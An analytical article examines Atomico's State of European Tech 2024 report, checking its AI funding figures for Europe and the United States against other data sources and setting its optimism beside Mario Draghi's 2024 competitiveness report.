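# Tom Wehmeier and the State of European Tech 2024: AI Funding and Europe's Competitiveness Gap

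## The report, its authors and how its figures are made

In November 2024 the London venture capital firm Atomico (2024) estimated that AI companies would raise about $47 billion in the United States that year and nearly $11 billion in Europe. The estimates appeared in *State of European Tech 2024*, the tenth edition of a report on European technology companies that the firm has published every year since 2015. Atomico (2024) planned the 40-page first edition as a one-off. The tenth has more than 100 charts and covers 41 European countries, including the United Kingdom.

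Venture capital (VC) is money invested in young private companies in return for a share of ownership. A venture firm raises most of it from outside backers called limited partners, such as pension funds, insurers and governments. It makes its profit when a company it backed is sold or lists on a stock exchange. Start-ups raise the money in rounds, which usually run from pre-seed and seed through Series A, B, C and onward. Atomico puts the median European seed round in 2024 at $1.4 million and the median Series C at $55 million. Because these labels are loose, *State of European Tech 2024* mostly sorts rounds by size instead. Rounds below $15 million are early-stage, and those of $15 million or more are growth-stage. A mega-round is $250 million or more. Atomico's *State of European Tech* (2023) used that term for anything over $100 million, so mega-round counts from the two editions are not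 comparable.

### Who wrote it, and what they stand to gain

Tom Wehmeier founded the report and wrote the tenth edition with Sarah Guemouri and Hanna-Stina Sonts, both of Atomico's research team. Wehmeier runs that team and is called Head of Insights in some places and Head of Intelligence in others. According to S&P Global, the team is meant to help the firm make better decisions and have more valuable conversations with founders and limited partners, and Sonts's work supports the search for investments. Gareth Carless, a data scientist at the firm, built an AI tool that produced the first draft of the commentary for each chart, according to the acknowledgements in Atomico's *SoET Community* (2024).

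Atomico, which the Skype co-founder Niklas Zennström launched in 2006, makes its money by investing in European start-ups. In *A word from* (2024), it counted 155 companies as partners, including Klarna, Stripe and DeepL, a German AI translation company that also appears in the report's AI chapter as an example of European success. The firm gains if more capital flows to companies like these. Start-ups in which it already holds shares could raise their next round more easily, probably at a higher price. If pension funds put more money into European venture capital, as the report urges, Atomico could also manage some of it.

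The report's four sponsors also have a commercial interest in start-ups. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells them cloud computing, and HSBC Innovation Banking provides them with banking and loans. The law firm Orrick closed more than 350 European venture deals for clients in 2023. Slush runs the start-up conference where Wehmeier's team presents the results.

This interest is more likely to affect which comparisons the authors choose and what they recommend than the counts themselves. The deals come from outside data firms, and anyone with access to the same databases can check them. A European venture investor benefits when readers believe that Europe has grown fast or that it is short of capital. The tenth edition makes both points at length, and both may be true.

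The introductory pages contain easily confused statements from several parties. Wehmeier signed a short one containing the report's most quoted opinion, that "unwarranted pessimism is the central barrier to Europe's success." Guemouri signed another, asking for more pension-fund and government money. The long foreword around them is credited only to Atomico. In it, the firm makes a related argument about mindset, forecasts an $8 trillion European technology sector in ten years, and backs EU Inc, a proposed single company form valid across the European Union. The sponsors also contributed statements. Jon Jones of AWS, for example, wrote that the report "certifies Europe's role in the future of technology". Startups Magazine's *The State of European Tech 10th anniversary report* kept his signed quotation separate from those of the two authors.

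The foreword also mentions Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, among the reasons for that year's flat mood. In September 2024 Draghi had delivered a report to the European Commission on the future of European competitiveness, which gave a sober diagnosis of the European Union's weak growth and its lag in technology. His report covers only the EU and so leaves out the United Kingdom. This is a large omission for AI, since British companies account for $3.8 billion of Atomico's AI total of nearly $11 billion.

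### From a deal to a yearly total

Funding figures are compiled from individual deals. When an investment in a start-up is announced, data firms such as Dealroom and Crunchbase add it to their databases, and Atomico filters the records. Atomico's *6.4 appendix* (2023), the methodology notes to the previous edition, describes the filters as consistent across the years. They exclude Russia, Turkey and Israel, as well as life sciences, including drug discovery. They keep only technology companies, with the help of a language model trained to spot consultancies, venture firms and traditional businesses that merely have a website. Atomico counts only venture capital, which leaves out private equity, takeovers, stock-market listings and convertibles (loans that can turn into shares). A chart note from Atomico (2023) also excludes grants, debt and sales of existing shares.

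The headline total excludes the $4.7 billion that European technology companies borrowed in the first three quarters of 2024. Drug discovery is also hard to separate from technology now that AI companies do it. Atomico's *State of European Tech 2025* (2025) includes Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-discovery company that came out of Google's DeepMind, among that year's new billion-dollar technology companies.

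For the 2024 edition the team stopped counting on 30 September, because the report had to appear in November. The last three months are a projection. The chart notes of other editions describe it only as an extrapolation from the year to date, but the published numbers fit the simplest possible method:

full-year total = nine-month total × 12/9

Atomico put the $4.7 billion of debt at 14% of venture funding, which implies about $33.6 billion of venture capital in nine months. Scaling that to twelve months gives $44.8 billion, close to the published projection of $45 billion. The 2025 edition's figures fit the same calculation, with $33 billion in nine months and $44 billion for the year.

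Atomico does not make clear whether the AI figures include such a projection. Its AI chapter says that the United Kingdom had invested $4 billion "so far in 2024" but that the United States "will have invested" $47 billion in 2024, although both numbers come from the same table. The figures for deep tech (companies built on new science or engineering, including AI) allow a rough check. The chapter gives deep tech investment as $14 billion "so far", and elsewhere as 33% of the year's capital. A third of the projected $45 billion is about $15 billion, while a third of the nine-month total is only $11 billion. It therefore seems more likely that the deep tech figure, at least, includes a projection for the full year.

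If the projection also applies to AI, the American figure contains about $35 billion of recorded deals and $12 billion of assumed ones. That assumption is fragile because single companies can raise billions. OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion round just after the cut-off, more than half of what would be projected for the whole American AI sector in that quarter. Atomico's team dealt with this problem a year later by excluding a single $40 billion OpenAI round before extrapolating American funding for a comparison with GDP.

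Annual totals keep changing after the year ends. The table compares the totals for three years across four publications. The earliest is Atomico's *First Look* (2023), a set of slides, with data up to mid-May, for a Berlin conference. The projection from the 2023 edition is as reported in ITPro's *European tech investment plummets despite AI interest*, and the 2025 figures are as reported in Sifted's *10 key findings from Atomico’s State of European Tech report* (2025).

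| Published | Total for 2021 | Total for 2023 | Total for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $106 billion | $51 billion (forecast) | – |
| 2023 edition | – | $45 billion (projected) | – |
| 2024 edition | $101 billion | $47 billion | $45 billion (projected) |
| 2025 edition | – | $43 billion | $41 billion |

The report leads readers to expect the increase from $45 billion to $47 billion. Companies often announce rounds six months to a year late, so databases record them late too. Ian Hathaway, who writes on venture capital, explains that the smallest rounds lag most because many set no share price and so don't appear in a company's ownership records until it raises a later round that does. On this reasoning, Atomico expected the 2024 total to rise toward the 2023 level.

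It fell instead, and so did the total for 2023. Late announcements can only add money, so something else must have lowered these figures, most likely a change in which companies or deals Atomico counts. The 2024 edition reports a 5% fall in European funding from the year before, but the later revisions to both years are larger than that, so changes that small are best ignored. The gap of more than four to one in AI funding is too large for revisions on this scale to close. Late reporting should hardly affect it, since the rounds reported late are mostly small.

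One of the report's best-known numbers is its estimate of a $375 billion growth funding gap over ten years. Of companies founded in 2015, 8.3% in the United States went on to raise a round of $15 million or more, against 4.1% in Europe. European companies had raised $300 billion in growth-stage rounds since 2015, and the report calculates that with American odds they would have raised twice as much, which gives a shortfall of $300 billion. It then adds $75 billion for which European companies had relied on American investors. The $300 billion shortfall is based on companies founded in a single year, and assumes that Europe had twice as many businesses worth backing at that size. The $75 billion did reach European companies. The total is therefore an estimate of missing *domestic* capital, and the foreword is too loose when it says that Europe "underfunded" its growth companies by the whole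 amount.

### Sectors, themes and clusters

Any figure for AI funding depends on which companies count as AI companies. Atomico places every company in one sector, a broad industry such as Finance or Transportation. It also gives each company one or more themes, from a list of more than 70, to describe what the company sells. In 2024 the team added clusters, which it found by analysing how start-ups describe themselves. Each company belongs to only one cluster, and the clusters are meant to catch new ideas early, such as AI tools for real estate.

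AI is a theme, labelled "AI / ML" (for machine learning), that ranges from generative AI and computing infrastructure to general applications. Themes overlap, so a company that uses AI to manage electricity grids can count toward both AI and energy. Theme shares therefore add up to more than 100%, and subtracting one from another does not show what is left.

The 2024 edition gives at least three figures that readers could take for AI's share of European funding. Enabling Technologies, the sector that includes AI and semiconductors, received 18%, but that figure counts chipmakers and leaves out AI companies filed under Finance or Health. Deep tech received 33%. The AI / ML theme received nearly $11 billion out of $45 billion, or about 24%, and only this figure matches the comparison with the United States.

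Other organisations define AI companies differently. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, counts a private company as an AI start-up if it develops and delivers all or part of an AI system, or if its products "rely significantly" on one. This definition is broad enough that most software companies could argue they met it by 2026. Differences in definition have a large effect on totals. For 2025, Capital Riesgo reported Atomico's projection of $14 billion for AI in Europe, while Pärson (2026), a partner at the venture firm Northzone, gave $21.8 billion in an opinion piece for *Fortune*. A strong final quarter could explain some of the difference, but to explain all of it, the last three months of 2025 would have had to bring in more than the first nine together. A good part of the difference must therefore come from what each source counts.

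A theme can also grow without any new money, when existing companies start to describe their products as AI. This mainly affects comparisons over time. It should matter less when comparing Europe with the United States in a single year, because Atomico applies the same labels to both.

### The survey

Alongside the funding data, Atomico surveys people in the industry for their views. Davies (2024) reported for Euronews, in *European tech in 2024*, that more than 3,500 founders, operators and investors from 41 countries responded to the tenth edition's survey between September and October 2024. Atomico describes the answers as coming "from our readers", and in the previous edition it thanked supporters who had helped to "share the survey far and wide". Respondents chose to take part, so they are not a random sample, and they probably follow the industry's debates more closely than the average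 founder does.

A survey like this is useful for comparing groups that answered the same question, such as founders and investors, and for finding out what worries people engaged enough to reply. It can't show what share of all European founders hold a view, and a margin of error would mean little, however many people answered. Changes from year to year are even harder to interpret, because they combine changes of opinion with changes in who responded. According to Sifted, the 2025 edition drew on just over 2,500 people, a smaller group that may well differ in makeup.

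In an optional, open question, the team asked which change of the past decade had been most positive, and almost half of the respondents answered. Atomico then used language models to group the replies into topics, and one reply could count under several. The percentages for questions like this depend on that grouping as well as on what people wrote.

The survey opened in the same month that Draghi's report came out, so some of the pessimism that Wehmeier calls unwarranted may be a reaction to that autumn's news rather than a settled view of Europe's prospects.

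## AI investment in Europe and the United States in 2024

Atomico's estimates of AI funding come from the themes chapter of *State of European Tech*, which ranks countries by how much their AI companies raised in 2024 and in 2015. The ranking has no row for Europe as a whole, so the one in the table comes from the chapter's text.

| | AI funding in 2024 | AI funding in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $47.2 billion | $7.4 billion |
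| Europe (41 countries) | nearly $11 billion | just over $1 billion |
| China | $10.9 billion | $9.4 billion |
| United Kingdom | $3.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Canada | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Germany | $1.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| France | $1.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Israel | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion |

British companies raised about a third of the European money. Companies in Britain, Germany and France together raised $6.3 billion, which leaves about $4.5 billion for the other 38 countries. None of those 38 can have raised more than about $0.6 billion, the amount that put India tenth in the ranking. Wayve, a British self-driving company, raised $1.1 billion in May 2024, according to Startups Magazine's *AI investments surged 62% to $110 billion in 2024*. That single round was more than a quarter of the British total and a tenth of the European one.

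AI's share of technology funding also varied by country. AI funding equalled about 29% of Atomico's total for all technology companies in the United Kingdom, 21% in Germany and 15% in France. The French share looks oddly low because France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large language models, and other counts of French AI funding are more than twice as high.

### AI's share of the money

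AI received 24% of venture investment in Europe, about 34% in the United States ($47.2 billion of $139 billion) and about 22% in China.

The themes chapter also reports that AI companies accounted for 23% of the number of European rounds under $5 million, close to AI's 24% share of the money invested in Europe. If a few giant rounds had brought in most of Europe's AI money, AI's share of the money would be well above its share of deals, as it was worldwide. fDi Intelligence, using preliminary figures from the data firm PitchBook for the last quarter of 2024, put AI at 50.8% of global venture money and 25.9% of deals. The comparison is loose because it sets one quarter of all the world's deals against nine months of small European ones, but it suggests that European investors were willing to back small AI companies and that Europe lacked very large AI rounds.

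### How much of the gap is about AI

Europe trailed the United States by about $36 billion in AI, but it also raised less money for everything else. To separate the two effects, it helps to write AI funding as the size of the venture market multiplied by AI's share of it:

United States: $139 billion × 34% = $47.2 billion

Europe: $45 billion × 24% = $11 billion

If the European market grew to the American size while AI's share stayed at 24%, European AI funding would rise to $34 billion. By this calculation, market size accounts for $23 billion of the gap and AI's lower share for the other $13 billion. If AI's share rose to 34% first, while the market stayed at $45 billion, AI funding would rise by only $4 billion, and market size would account for the remaining $32 billion. Both calculations are valid, but their results differ by about $9 billion because each extra percentage point of AI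 share adds more funding in a bigger market.

Outside AI, companies raised about $92 billion in the United States and $34 billion in Europe, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. If Europe had trailed by the same ratio in AI, its AI companies would have raised about $17.5 billion. By this estimate, only about $6.5 billion of the gap in AI funding is specific to AI. The other $30 billion or so comes from Europe's general shortage of venture capital, which affects AI companies and others alike.

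If European funds put the same share of their money into AI as American funds do, about $4 billion would move to AI from other start-ups, which would barely narrow the gap. Europe's venture market is also small relative to its economy. Atomico calculates that European funding over the past decade would have had to be 2.5 times higher to reach 0.5% of GDP, roughly the American level.

### "Far greater" momentum

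The themes chapter of *State of European Tech* interprets the same table more optimistically, describing Europe's momentum in AI as "far greater than that of the US". Europe's AI funding did grow faster in proportional terms. It rose about nine- or tenfold between 2015 and 2024, depending on rounding of the 2015 figure, while American funding rose 6.4-fold.

"Far greater" overstates the difference. Ninefold growth over nine years is about 28% a year, compared with about 23% in the United States. If both rates continued, Europe would catch up in 38 years, or in 29 years if its growth were tenfold rather than ninefold. Atomico's extrapolation for technology as a whole is more favorable to Europe, but it has Europe reaching $139 billion in 2034, a level the United States had already reached in 2024.

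In dollars, the gap between American and European AI funding grew from roughly $6 billion in 2015 to $36 billion in 2024. American AI companies raised about $40 billion more in 2024 than in 2015, while European ones raised about $10 billion more. Europe's growth rate is high in large part because it started from so little. Wayve's single round in 2024 was about as large as all European AI funding in 2015. Proportional growth is a fair measure of how far European investors have come, but dollar amounts matter more to a company that has to buy the same chips and hire the same researchers as an American rival.

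Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly compendium of AI statistics, shows that private AI investment rose 60% in Europe and 50.7% in the United States between 2023 and 2024. Investment grew by about $7 billion in Europe and $37 billion in the United States, and Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between them was widening.

Europe has drawn level with China in AI funding, as Atomico says, in large part because Chinese funding grew only from $9.4 billion to $10.9 billion in nine years.

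### Very large rounds and OpenAI

A common explanation for the American lead is that a handful of companies raise enormous sums. According to Atomico, mega-rounds of $250 million or more made up 44% of American funding for technology as a whole in 2024, compared with 21% to 34% in the boom years of 2021 and 2022.

Without its very large rounds, the American total falls from $139 billion to about $78 billion, still far above Europe's $45 billion. This comparison favors Europe, because the European figure includes its own mega-rounds, such as Wayve's. Very large American rounds therefore account for at most $61 billion of the $94 billion gap across all sectors, and at least a third of the gap comes from smaller rounds.

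Atomico gives no such split for AI alone, but AI funding is probably more concentrated in large rounds than the rest. The analytics firm CB Insights estimated that rounds of $100 million or more brought in 69% of the world's AI venture funding in 2024, according to Fintech News Switzerland. Stanford HAI counted 178 rounds of that size out of 3,526 AI rounds. The two databases differ, but together they imply that about one round in twenty supplied about two-thirds of the money.

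The themes chapter of *State of European Tech* draws attention to OpenAI's "outsized impact" on the American total. OpenAI's $10 billion round in 2023 made up 22% of everything that American deep tech companies raised that year. Its effect is smaller over a longer period, since it accounts for 7%, or about $17 billion, of the $245 billion that American AI companies have raised since 2015. OpenAI doesn't explain the 2024 figure, because its $6.6 billion round came too late to be among the recorded deals.

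It is harder to say whether the United States also has more AI start-ups. Stanford HAI counted 1,073 newly funded AI companies there in 2024. The six European countries in its top fifteen had 306 between them, 116 of those in the United Kingdom. Yet Dealroom and Prosus' *State of AI in Europe* (2026) puts the number of new venture-backed AI companies at about 900 a year on each side of the Atlantic. (Prosus is a technology investor.)

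Part of the disagreement may arise because Stanford HAI leaves out start-ups that have raised $1.5 million or less. The median European seed round is $1.4 million, so a typical European company that has raised only a seed round would be excluded. Its American equivalent would be counted, because the median American seed round is more than twice as large. If this threshold is the main reason for the disagreement, Europe starts about as many AI companies as the United States but gives them less money from the beginning.

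### The last three months of the year

Five American companies then raised a total of $32.2 billion between October and December 2024, which made the estimate inaccurate. *Venture Pulse Q4'24*, a report by the accounting firm KPMG, lists their deals among the largest of the quarter: $10 billion for the data software company Databricks, $6.6 billion for OpenAI, $6 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, $5.6 billion for the self-driving company Waymo and $4 billion for Anthropic. Europe had one AI round above $1 billion that quarter, $1.3 billion for the British data platform company GreenScale.

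If Atomico projected AI funding as it seems to have projected the overall total, its $47.2 billion figure for the United States includes about $12 billion for the last three months of 2024, and the true American total for the year was at least $68 billion. If the figure covers only the first nine months, the true total was at least $79 billion. Neither minimum includes smaller deals from the autumn.

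Dealroom's full-year figures from early 2025, as Startups Magazine reported them, put AI investment at $80.7 billion in the United States and $12.8 billion in Europe. That is a gap of $68 billion, compared with $36 billion in Atomico's figures, and a ratio of 6.3 to 1, up from 4.3 to 1. Atomico also uses Dealroom's database, so the longer period covered probably explains most of the change. Dealroom's American total is $33.5 billion higher than Atomico's, and the five rounds from late in the year account for between $20 billion and $32 billion of that difference.

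Tech.eu's *A quarter of VC capital was invested in AI in 2024* reported that Dealroom and the London venture firm Balderton Capital put European AI funding at $13.7 billion, or 25% of all venture capital, up from 15% four years earlier. Gülen (2025), in *Europe poured $8 billion into AI in 2024*, gave a much lower total of $8 billion, about 20% of European venture capital. For the United States, Bloomberg's *AI Startup Funding Hit a Record $97 Billion in 2024* (2025) used PitchBook data to report that AI companies raised $97 billion, almost half of the $209 billion raised by all American start-ups.

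| Count for 2024 | United States | Europe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomico (data to September) | $47.2 billion | nearly $11 billion | 4.3 |
| Dealroom, in Startups Magazine | $80.7 billion | $12.8 billion | 6.3 |
| Balderton and Dealroom, in Tech.eu | – | $13.7 billion | – |
| Gülen | – | $8 billion | – |
| PitchBook, in Bloomberg | $97 billion | – | – |
| Stanford HAI | $109.1 billion | $19.4 billion | 5.6 |

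The highest European total is more than twice the lowest, and differences in the time periods covered don't explain the gap. Much of it comes from what each organisation counts as an investment. Stanford HAI reports $4.3 billion for Swedish AI companies, while Atomico reports only $2 billion for all Swedish technology companies. Stanford HAI must therefore be counting large sums that Atomico excludes, and its category, "private investment", is broader than venture capital. Similarly, PitchBook reports $61.6 billion for European start-ups in all sectors, over a third more than Atomico's $45 billion. Dividing PitchBook's American figure by Atomico's European one gives a ratio of about 9 to 1, which means very little because the two organisations count different investments.

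Estimates also differ because they define an AI company differently. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* relies partly on keywords in company descriptions, so its results depend on how companies present themselves. Dealroom classes Databricks as an AI company, and classifying it as a database business instead would reduce the American total by $10 billion. Atomico excludes drug discovery, which may also explain some of the $2 billion to $3 billion by which Dealroom's European totals exceed its own, since Dealroom and Prosus list health among the largest areas of European AI.

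Dealroom's two totals for Europe, $12.8 billion and $13.7 billion, also differ slightly. The lower one covers "AI-first" companies, which may be a narrower group. The higher one is closer to the 2024 total of about $13.8 billion that can be calculated from what Dealroom and Prosus published in 2026.

Estimates of AI investment in individual countries are closer than the European totals suggest, except for France. Atomico counts $3.8 billion for the United Kingdom, Dealroom $4.3 billion and Stanford HAI $4.5 billion. For France, Atomico counts only $1.1 billion, compared with $2.7 billion from Dealroom and $2.6 billion from Stanford HAI. Atomico's French figure probably understates the full-year total.

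Tech.eu's article also describes the $13.7 billion as money for "generative AI" (systems that produce text, images or code). That can't be right, because Stanford HAI puts European investment in generative AI at only $1.5 billion in 2024. It puts US investment in generative AI, which includes companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, at $29 billion, almost 20 times as much. For all other AI companies, its figures give a ratio of about 4.5 to 1, which is much closer to the general venture gap.

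Dealroom's full-year figures give a larger estimate of the part of the gap specific to AI. In these figures, AI companies received 42% of American venture capital and about 25% of European. Other companies raised about $111 billion in the United States and $38 billion in Europe, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. At the same ratio, European AI companies would have raised about $28 billion instead of $12.8 billion. That difference of $15 billion is the part specific to AI, and it is more than double the $6.5 billion from Atomico's figures. Europe's general shortage of venture capital still explains more than three-quarters of the total gap in AI funding.

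## The authors' case and Draghi's diagnosis

Most of Europe's shortfall in AI funding comes from a general shortage of venture capital, which Atomico and Mario Draghi explained differently in the autumn of 2024. Atomico thought Europe had made great progress and risked losing it through lack of confidence. Draghi thought Europe's divided markets and heavy rules kept good companies from growing.

*State of European Tech* discusses Draghi's report only briefly. Atomico's foreword names him once, in a sentence linking the flat mood of 2024 to concerns about the EU's AI Act (which regulates AI systems by risk), the challenges in his report, and doubts about whether Europe can support breakthrough companies. In the investors chapter, Atomico repeats his warning about Europe falling further behind in AI and his call for a bigger budget for the European Investment Fund (EIF), which puts public money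 into venture funds. Atomico describes the EIF increase as part of an "€800B package", but Draghi's figure is an estimate of the extra investment the EU needs every year, much of it private.

### The case for confidence

The authors have plenty of evidence of progress. Atomico counts 35,000 early-stage European companies in 2024, up from 7,800 in 2015, and 358 companies that had reached a value of $1 billion, up from 72. European start-ups that raised a seed round in 2015 were slightly more likely than American ones to raise money again (44.3% against 41.5%), and Atomico finds them just as likely to reach a billion-dollar valuation. Venture funds in Europe have also earned returns in line with American ones, according to benchmarks from the investment adviser Cambridge Associates cited in the investors chapter.

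If investors and founders overlook all this, their pessimism could be self-fulfilling. A pension fund that expects poor returns stays out of European venture capital, and an engineer who expects a start-up to fail takes a job at Google instead. Companies then grow more slowly, which seems to prove the pessimists right. This is the most plausible reading of Wehmeier's statement that "unwarranted pessimism" is the main thing holding Europe back. He introduces that view with "we believe" and acknowledges in the same statement that survey respondents named other problems, from research to regulation.

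The foreword also advises Europeans to "stop comparing our journey to the US". One reasonable argument for this is that a young market will look weak beside an old one even when it is growing well, and Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the payments company Wise, says in Atomico's report that Europe is perhaps 30 years behind Silicon Valley. But the authors make the comparison themselves when they use American odds to calculate the growth funding gap, their main argument for more capital.

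They group their remedies under "six keys": capital at scale, liquidity (chances for investors to sell their shares), customers, regulation, talent and the commercial use of research. The foreword is most specific about EU Inc. and more pension money for venture capital.

### Tenfold growth and the road to 2034

Atomico's foreword describes a "10x increase in the pool of capital available", based on European companies raising $43 billion between 2005 and 2014 and $426 billion between 2015 and 2024. Yearly investment only tripled over the second decade, from $15 billion in 2015 to a projected $45 billion in 2024. The tenfold figure is much higher because much of the growth came before the end of 2015, and investment that year was already about 3.5 times the yearly average of the previous decade. The 2021 boom also raised the figure, supplying almost a quarter of the second decade's total.

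Atomico says that American funding grew 2.8 times, from $249 billion to $1.2 trillion, but those totals give growth of 4.8 times. Europe still grew faster, but its multiple was about twice the American one, rather than the three and a half times implied by the 2.8 figure.

Atomico's projection that Europe will reach the American level of 2024, $139 billion a year, by 2034 assumes that European funding keeps growing at 13% a year. By then American funding, growing at its own rate of 8%, would be about $300 billion, and the difference between the two would have widened from $94 billion to nearly $150 billion. Europe would draw level only when

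$45 billion × 1.13ⁿ = $139 billion × 1.08ⁿ

which takes about 25 years. Both regions would then be raising more than $900 billion a year, so the calculation is better read as a check on the 2034 claim than as a forecast.

Even 25 years depends on a favorable starting date, as Atomico's own growth figures make clear.

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2015 to 2024 | 13% | 8% |
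| Total change, 2020 to 2024 | 20% | 21% |
| Change, 2023 to 2024 | −5% | 16% |

Europe did all of its catching up before 2020. Since then the two regions have grown at almost the same rate, and if that continued, Europe would never close the gap.

The foreword's forecast of an $8 trillion technology sector in ten years implies more modest growth of 10% a year, but it fits poorly with the accompanying forecast of 20 million jobs. The sector's value would rise about 2.5 times while its workforce grew more than fivefold from 3.5 million, so the value per worker would fall by more than half.

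### What Draghi found

Draghi's report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), starts with productivity. The EU's output per hour worked rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, and has since fallen below 80%. Draghi attributes most of the recent divergence to technology. Excluding the main computing and information sectors, EU productivity growth trailed American growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2019.

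Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. No EU company worth more than €100 billion was founded from scratch in the past fifty years, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion were. Large European companies keep spending their research money on mature products, above all cars, and few new companies grow big enough to change the pattern.

Europe files 17% of the world's patent applications, not far behind the United States' 21%, and Draghi writes that "the problem is not that Europe lacks ideas or ambition." But companies put only about a third of the inventions patented by European universities and research institutes to commercial use. Start-ups that reach the market face different rules in each country. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the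 United States.

American developers have produced about 70% of AI foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) since 2017. heise online's *Draghi competition report* gives a more exact figure of 73%, with another 15% from China. American companies receive 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, compared with 6% for EU companies.

Draghi considers it too late to build European rivals to the big American cloud companies, but he thinks EU companies can still lead in "selected segments" of AI. The EU has about 22% of the world's activity in autonomous robotics and 17% in AI services. He wants companies in ten industries, including cars, energy and pharmaceuticals, to pool data and train models for their own needs, with EU funding and some protection from competition law. He would also give start-ups more time on public supercomputers, perhaps in return for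 shares.

Draghi's hope is narrower than Atomico's. In the themes chapter, Atomico writes that "it's not too late for Europe to catch up" with the United States in funding. Draghi cites an estimate that training a single leading model could cost $10 billion by the end of the decade, nearly as much as all European AI companies raised in 2024. His emphasis on industrial uses makes sense at that price, but it would leave Europe dependent on foreign models. According to heise online, Draghi warns of this dependence and thinks Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha need large investments to compete.

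Draghi's figures also leave out the United Kingdom. Without British companies, Atomico's total for European AI falls from nearly $11 billion to about $7 billion, the American lead grows from 4.3 times to almost 7 times, and Europe is no longer level with China. Some of Atomico's optimism about AI therefore depends on the UK, which is outside the EU and whose law EU Inc would not change.

### Money first or markets first

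Atomico and Draghi agree on much of the policy. Draghi proposes an "Innovative European Company", a legal form much like EU Inc. A start-up that chose it would have one digital identity across the EU and could open subsidiaries without incorporating again in each country. Company and insolvency law, and a few parts of labor and tax law, would be the same everywhere. He also wants the EU to guide pension plans toward innovative companies and to review the capital rules for insurers. Atomico and Draghi both consider the lack of large later rounds a serious problem.

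Atomico and Draghi disagree about the cause of Europe's competitiveness gap. Atomico blames a lack of capital, which it measures as a $375 billion growth funding gap. That sum includes $75 billion for which companies relied on American investors. Atomico bases this figure on the United States and China, where domestic investors supply about 80% of growth-stage money. European investors would have had to put in $75 billion more since 2015 to reach that share.

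The sum is inconsistent because it applies the 80% standard to the $300 billion that companies raised, but treats all of the $300 billion that companies didn't raise as European investors' share. Applying the standard to both amounts gives a domestic gap of about $315 billion.

A bigger difficulty for the argument is that the missing companies may have lacked prospects rather than capital. Draghi argues that "lower levels of VC finance in Europe reflect lower levels of demand". A software company that can easily sell only in Portugal needs less money than one that can sell across the United States, and offers investors a smaller potential return. On this view, until the market grew, more capital would mostly raise share prices or go to weaker companies.

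Atomico's evidence gives Draghi some support. Valuations are 29% to 52% lower in Europe than in the United States, depending on the stage. A shortage of capital could explain this, but so could poorer prospects. Returns help distinguish between these explanations. If many excellent companies went without money, investors who backed European start-ups at those low prices should have earned more than American investors, but the Cambridge Associates benchmarks show equal returns. That result is the best support for Wehmeier's view on pessimism, but it also counts against the $375 billion figure. It is weak evidence about later rounds, though, because the benchmarks cover venture funds as a whole.

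Draghi's explanation does not easily account for differences within Europe. Over the past decade, venture investment equalled 0.52% of GDP in Sweden, almost the same as the American 0.53%, but less than 0.10% in Italy and Poland. All three countries belong to the same fragmented single market, so national factors must also matter, such as savings systems, the number of experienced founders, or a habit of selling abroad from the start.

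In its summary of the funding gap, Atomico (2024) counts more than 1,000 European companies since 2015 that turned to the United States for a lead investor, the one who sets a round's terms. This shows that Europe had companies worth backing, but also that many of them got funded. Draghi accepts that fast-growing companies can usually raise money internationally. He wants local capital so that more of the benefits stay in Europe, which is a better argument for the $75 billion than the idea that companies went unfunded.

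Venture capital figures may also exaggerate the shortage. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, quoted in its *The state of startup creation in Europe* (2024), said that European start-ups rely much more on public funding and bank loans. Such money can keep a small company going, but it rarely replaces a growth-stage round.

European pension funds could fill only a small part of the gap on any realistic schedule. They put $858 million into European venture funds in 2023, about 0.01% of the $9 trillion they manage. HSBC Innovation Banking, in its statement for the report, puts the rate for American pension funds at 0.029%. If European funds matched that rate, they would invest about $1.7 billion more each year. The $375 billion gap averages $37.5 billion a year, more than twenty times as much.

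### Pessimism and the survey

Atomico's survey shows that the mood had worsened. In 2024, 40% of founders were less optimistic about the future of European technology, up from 8% in 2015, while the optimistic share fell from 55% to 34%. Among investors, the less optimistic share rose from 6% to 26%, though almost twice as many were still positive in 2024.

The question behind the 40% figure appears to ask how people felt compared with a year earlier, so the figure could include founders who had gone from very hopeful to fairly hopeful. Other answers suggest that many respondents already took the long view that Wehmeier recommends. In the talent chapter, Atomico reports that 39% thought it was a worse time to become a founder than a year before, but 59% thought it was a better time than ten years before. More than half of founders would start their company in the same country again, and another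 17% would choose a different European country.

When asked in an optional open question what Europe should prioritize over the next decade, 47% of respondents named regulation and policy, including a more unified market, and 37% named capital and funding. Among those with a negative view of Europe's future, 41% named less bureaucracy, ten percentage points more than among respondents overall. These pessimists had specific complaints, most of which Draghi shared.

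Respondents also viewed the AI Act negatively, most of all venture investors and the limited partners who fund them. Draghi objects to the Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold that some leading models had already passed. But the Act had come into force only that August and most of its obligations did not yet apply, so respondents were judging what they expected from it. Data privacy law, which had applied since 2018, was unpopular with every group. A European payments directive that opened the market to new companies had the highest share of positive answers, at 40%, which suggests that respondents did not object to regulation as such.

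The best evidence for Wehmeier's claim comes from limited partners. Atomico asked them what kept their peers from making a first investment in European venture capital, and 21% said those peers knew too little about it. If European returns do match American ones, those peers are staying away by mistake. But a third of the limited partners pointed to the difficulty of getting money back out, which better morale wouldn't fix while few companies were being sold or listed.

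Over the whole decade, the share of optimistic founders fell by 21 percentage points while yearly investment tripled. The survey can't establish whether pessimism holds investment back, because its respondents are volunteers and the group changes. Funding might have grown even faster if founders had been more optimistic. But nothing in the survey or the funding data shows that pessimism is a bigger obstacle than regulation, market size or the shortage of exits.

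## How commentators read the report, and what later figures show

Most press coverage of *State of European Tech 2024* summarized it. Journalists emphasized different numbers but hardly tested Atomico's calculations or challenged Wehmeier's views on pessimism.

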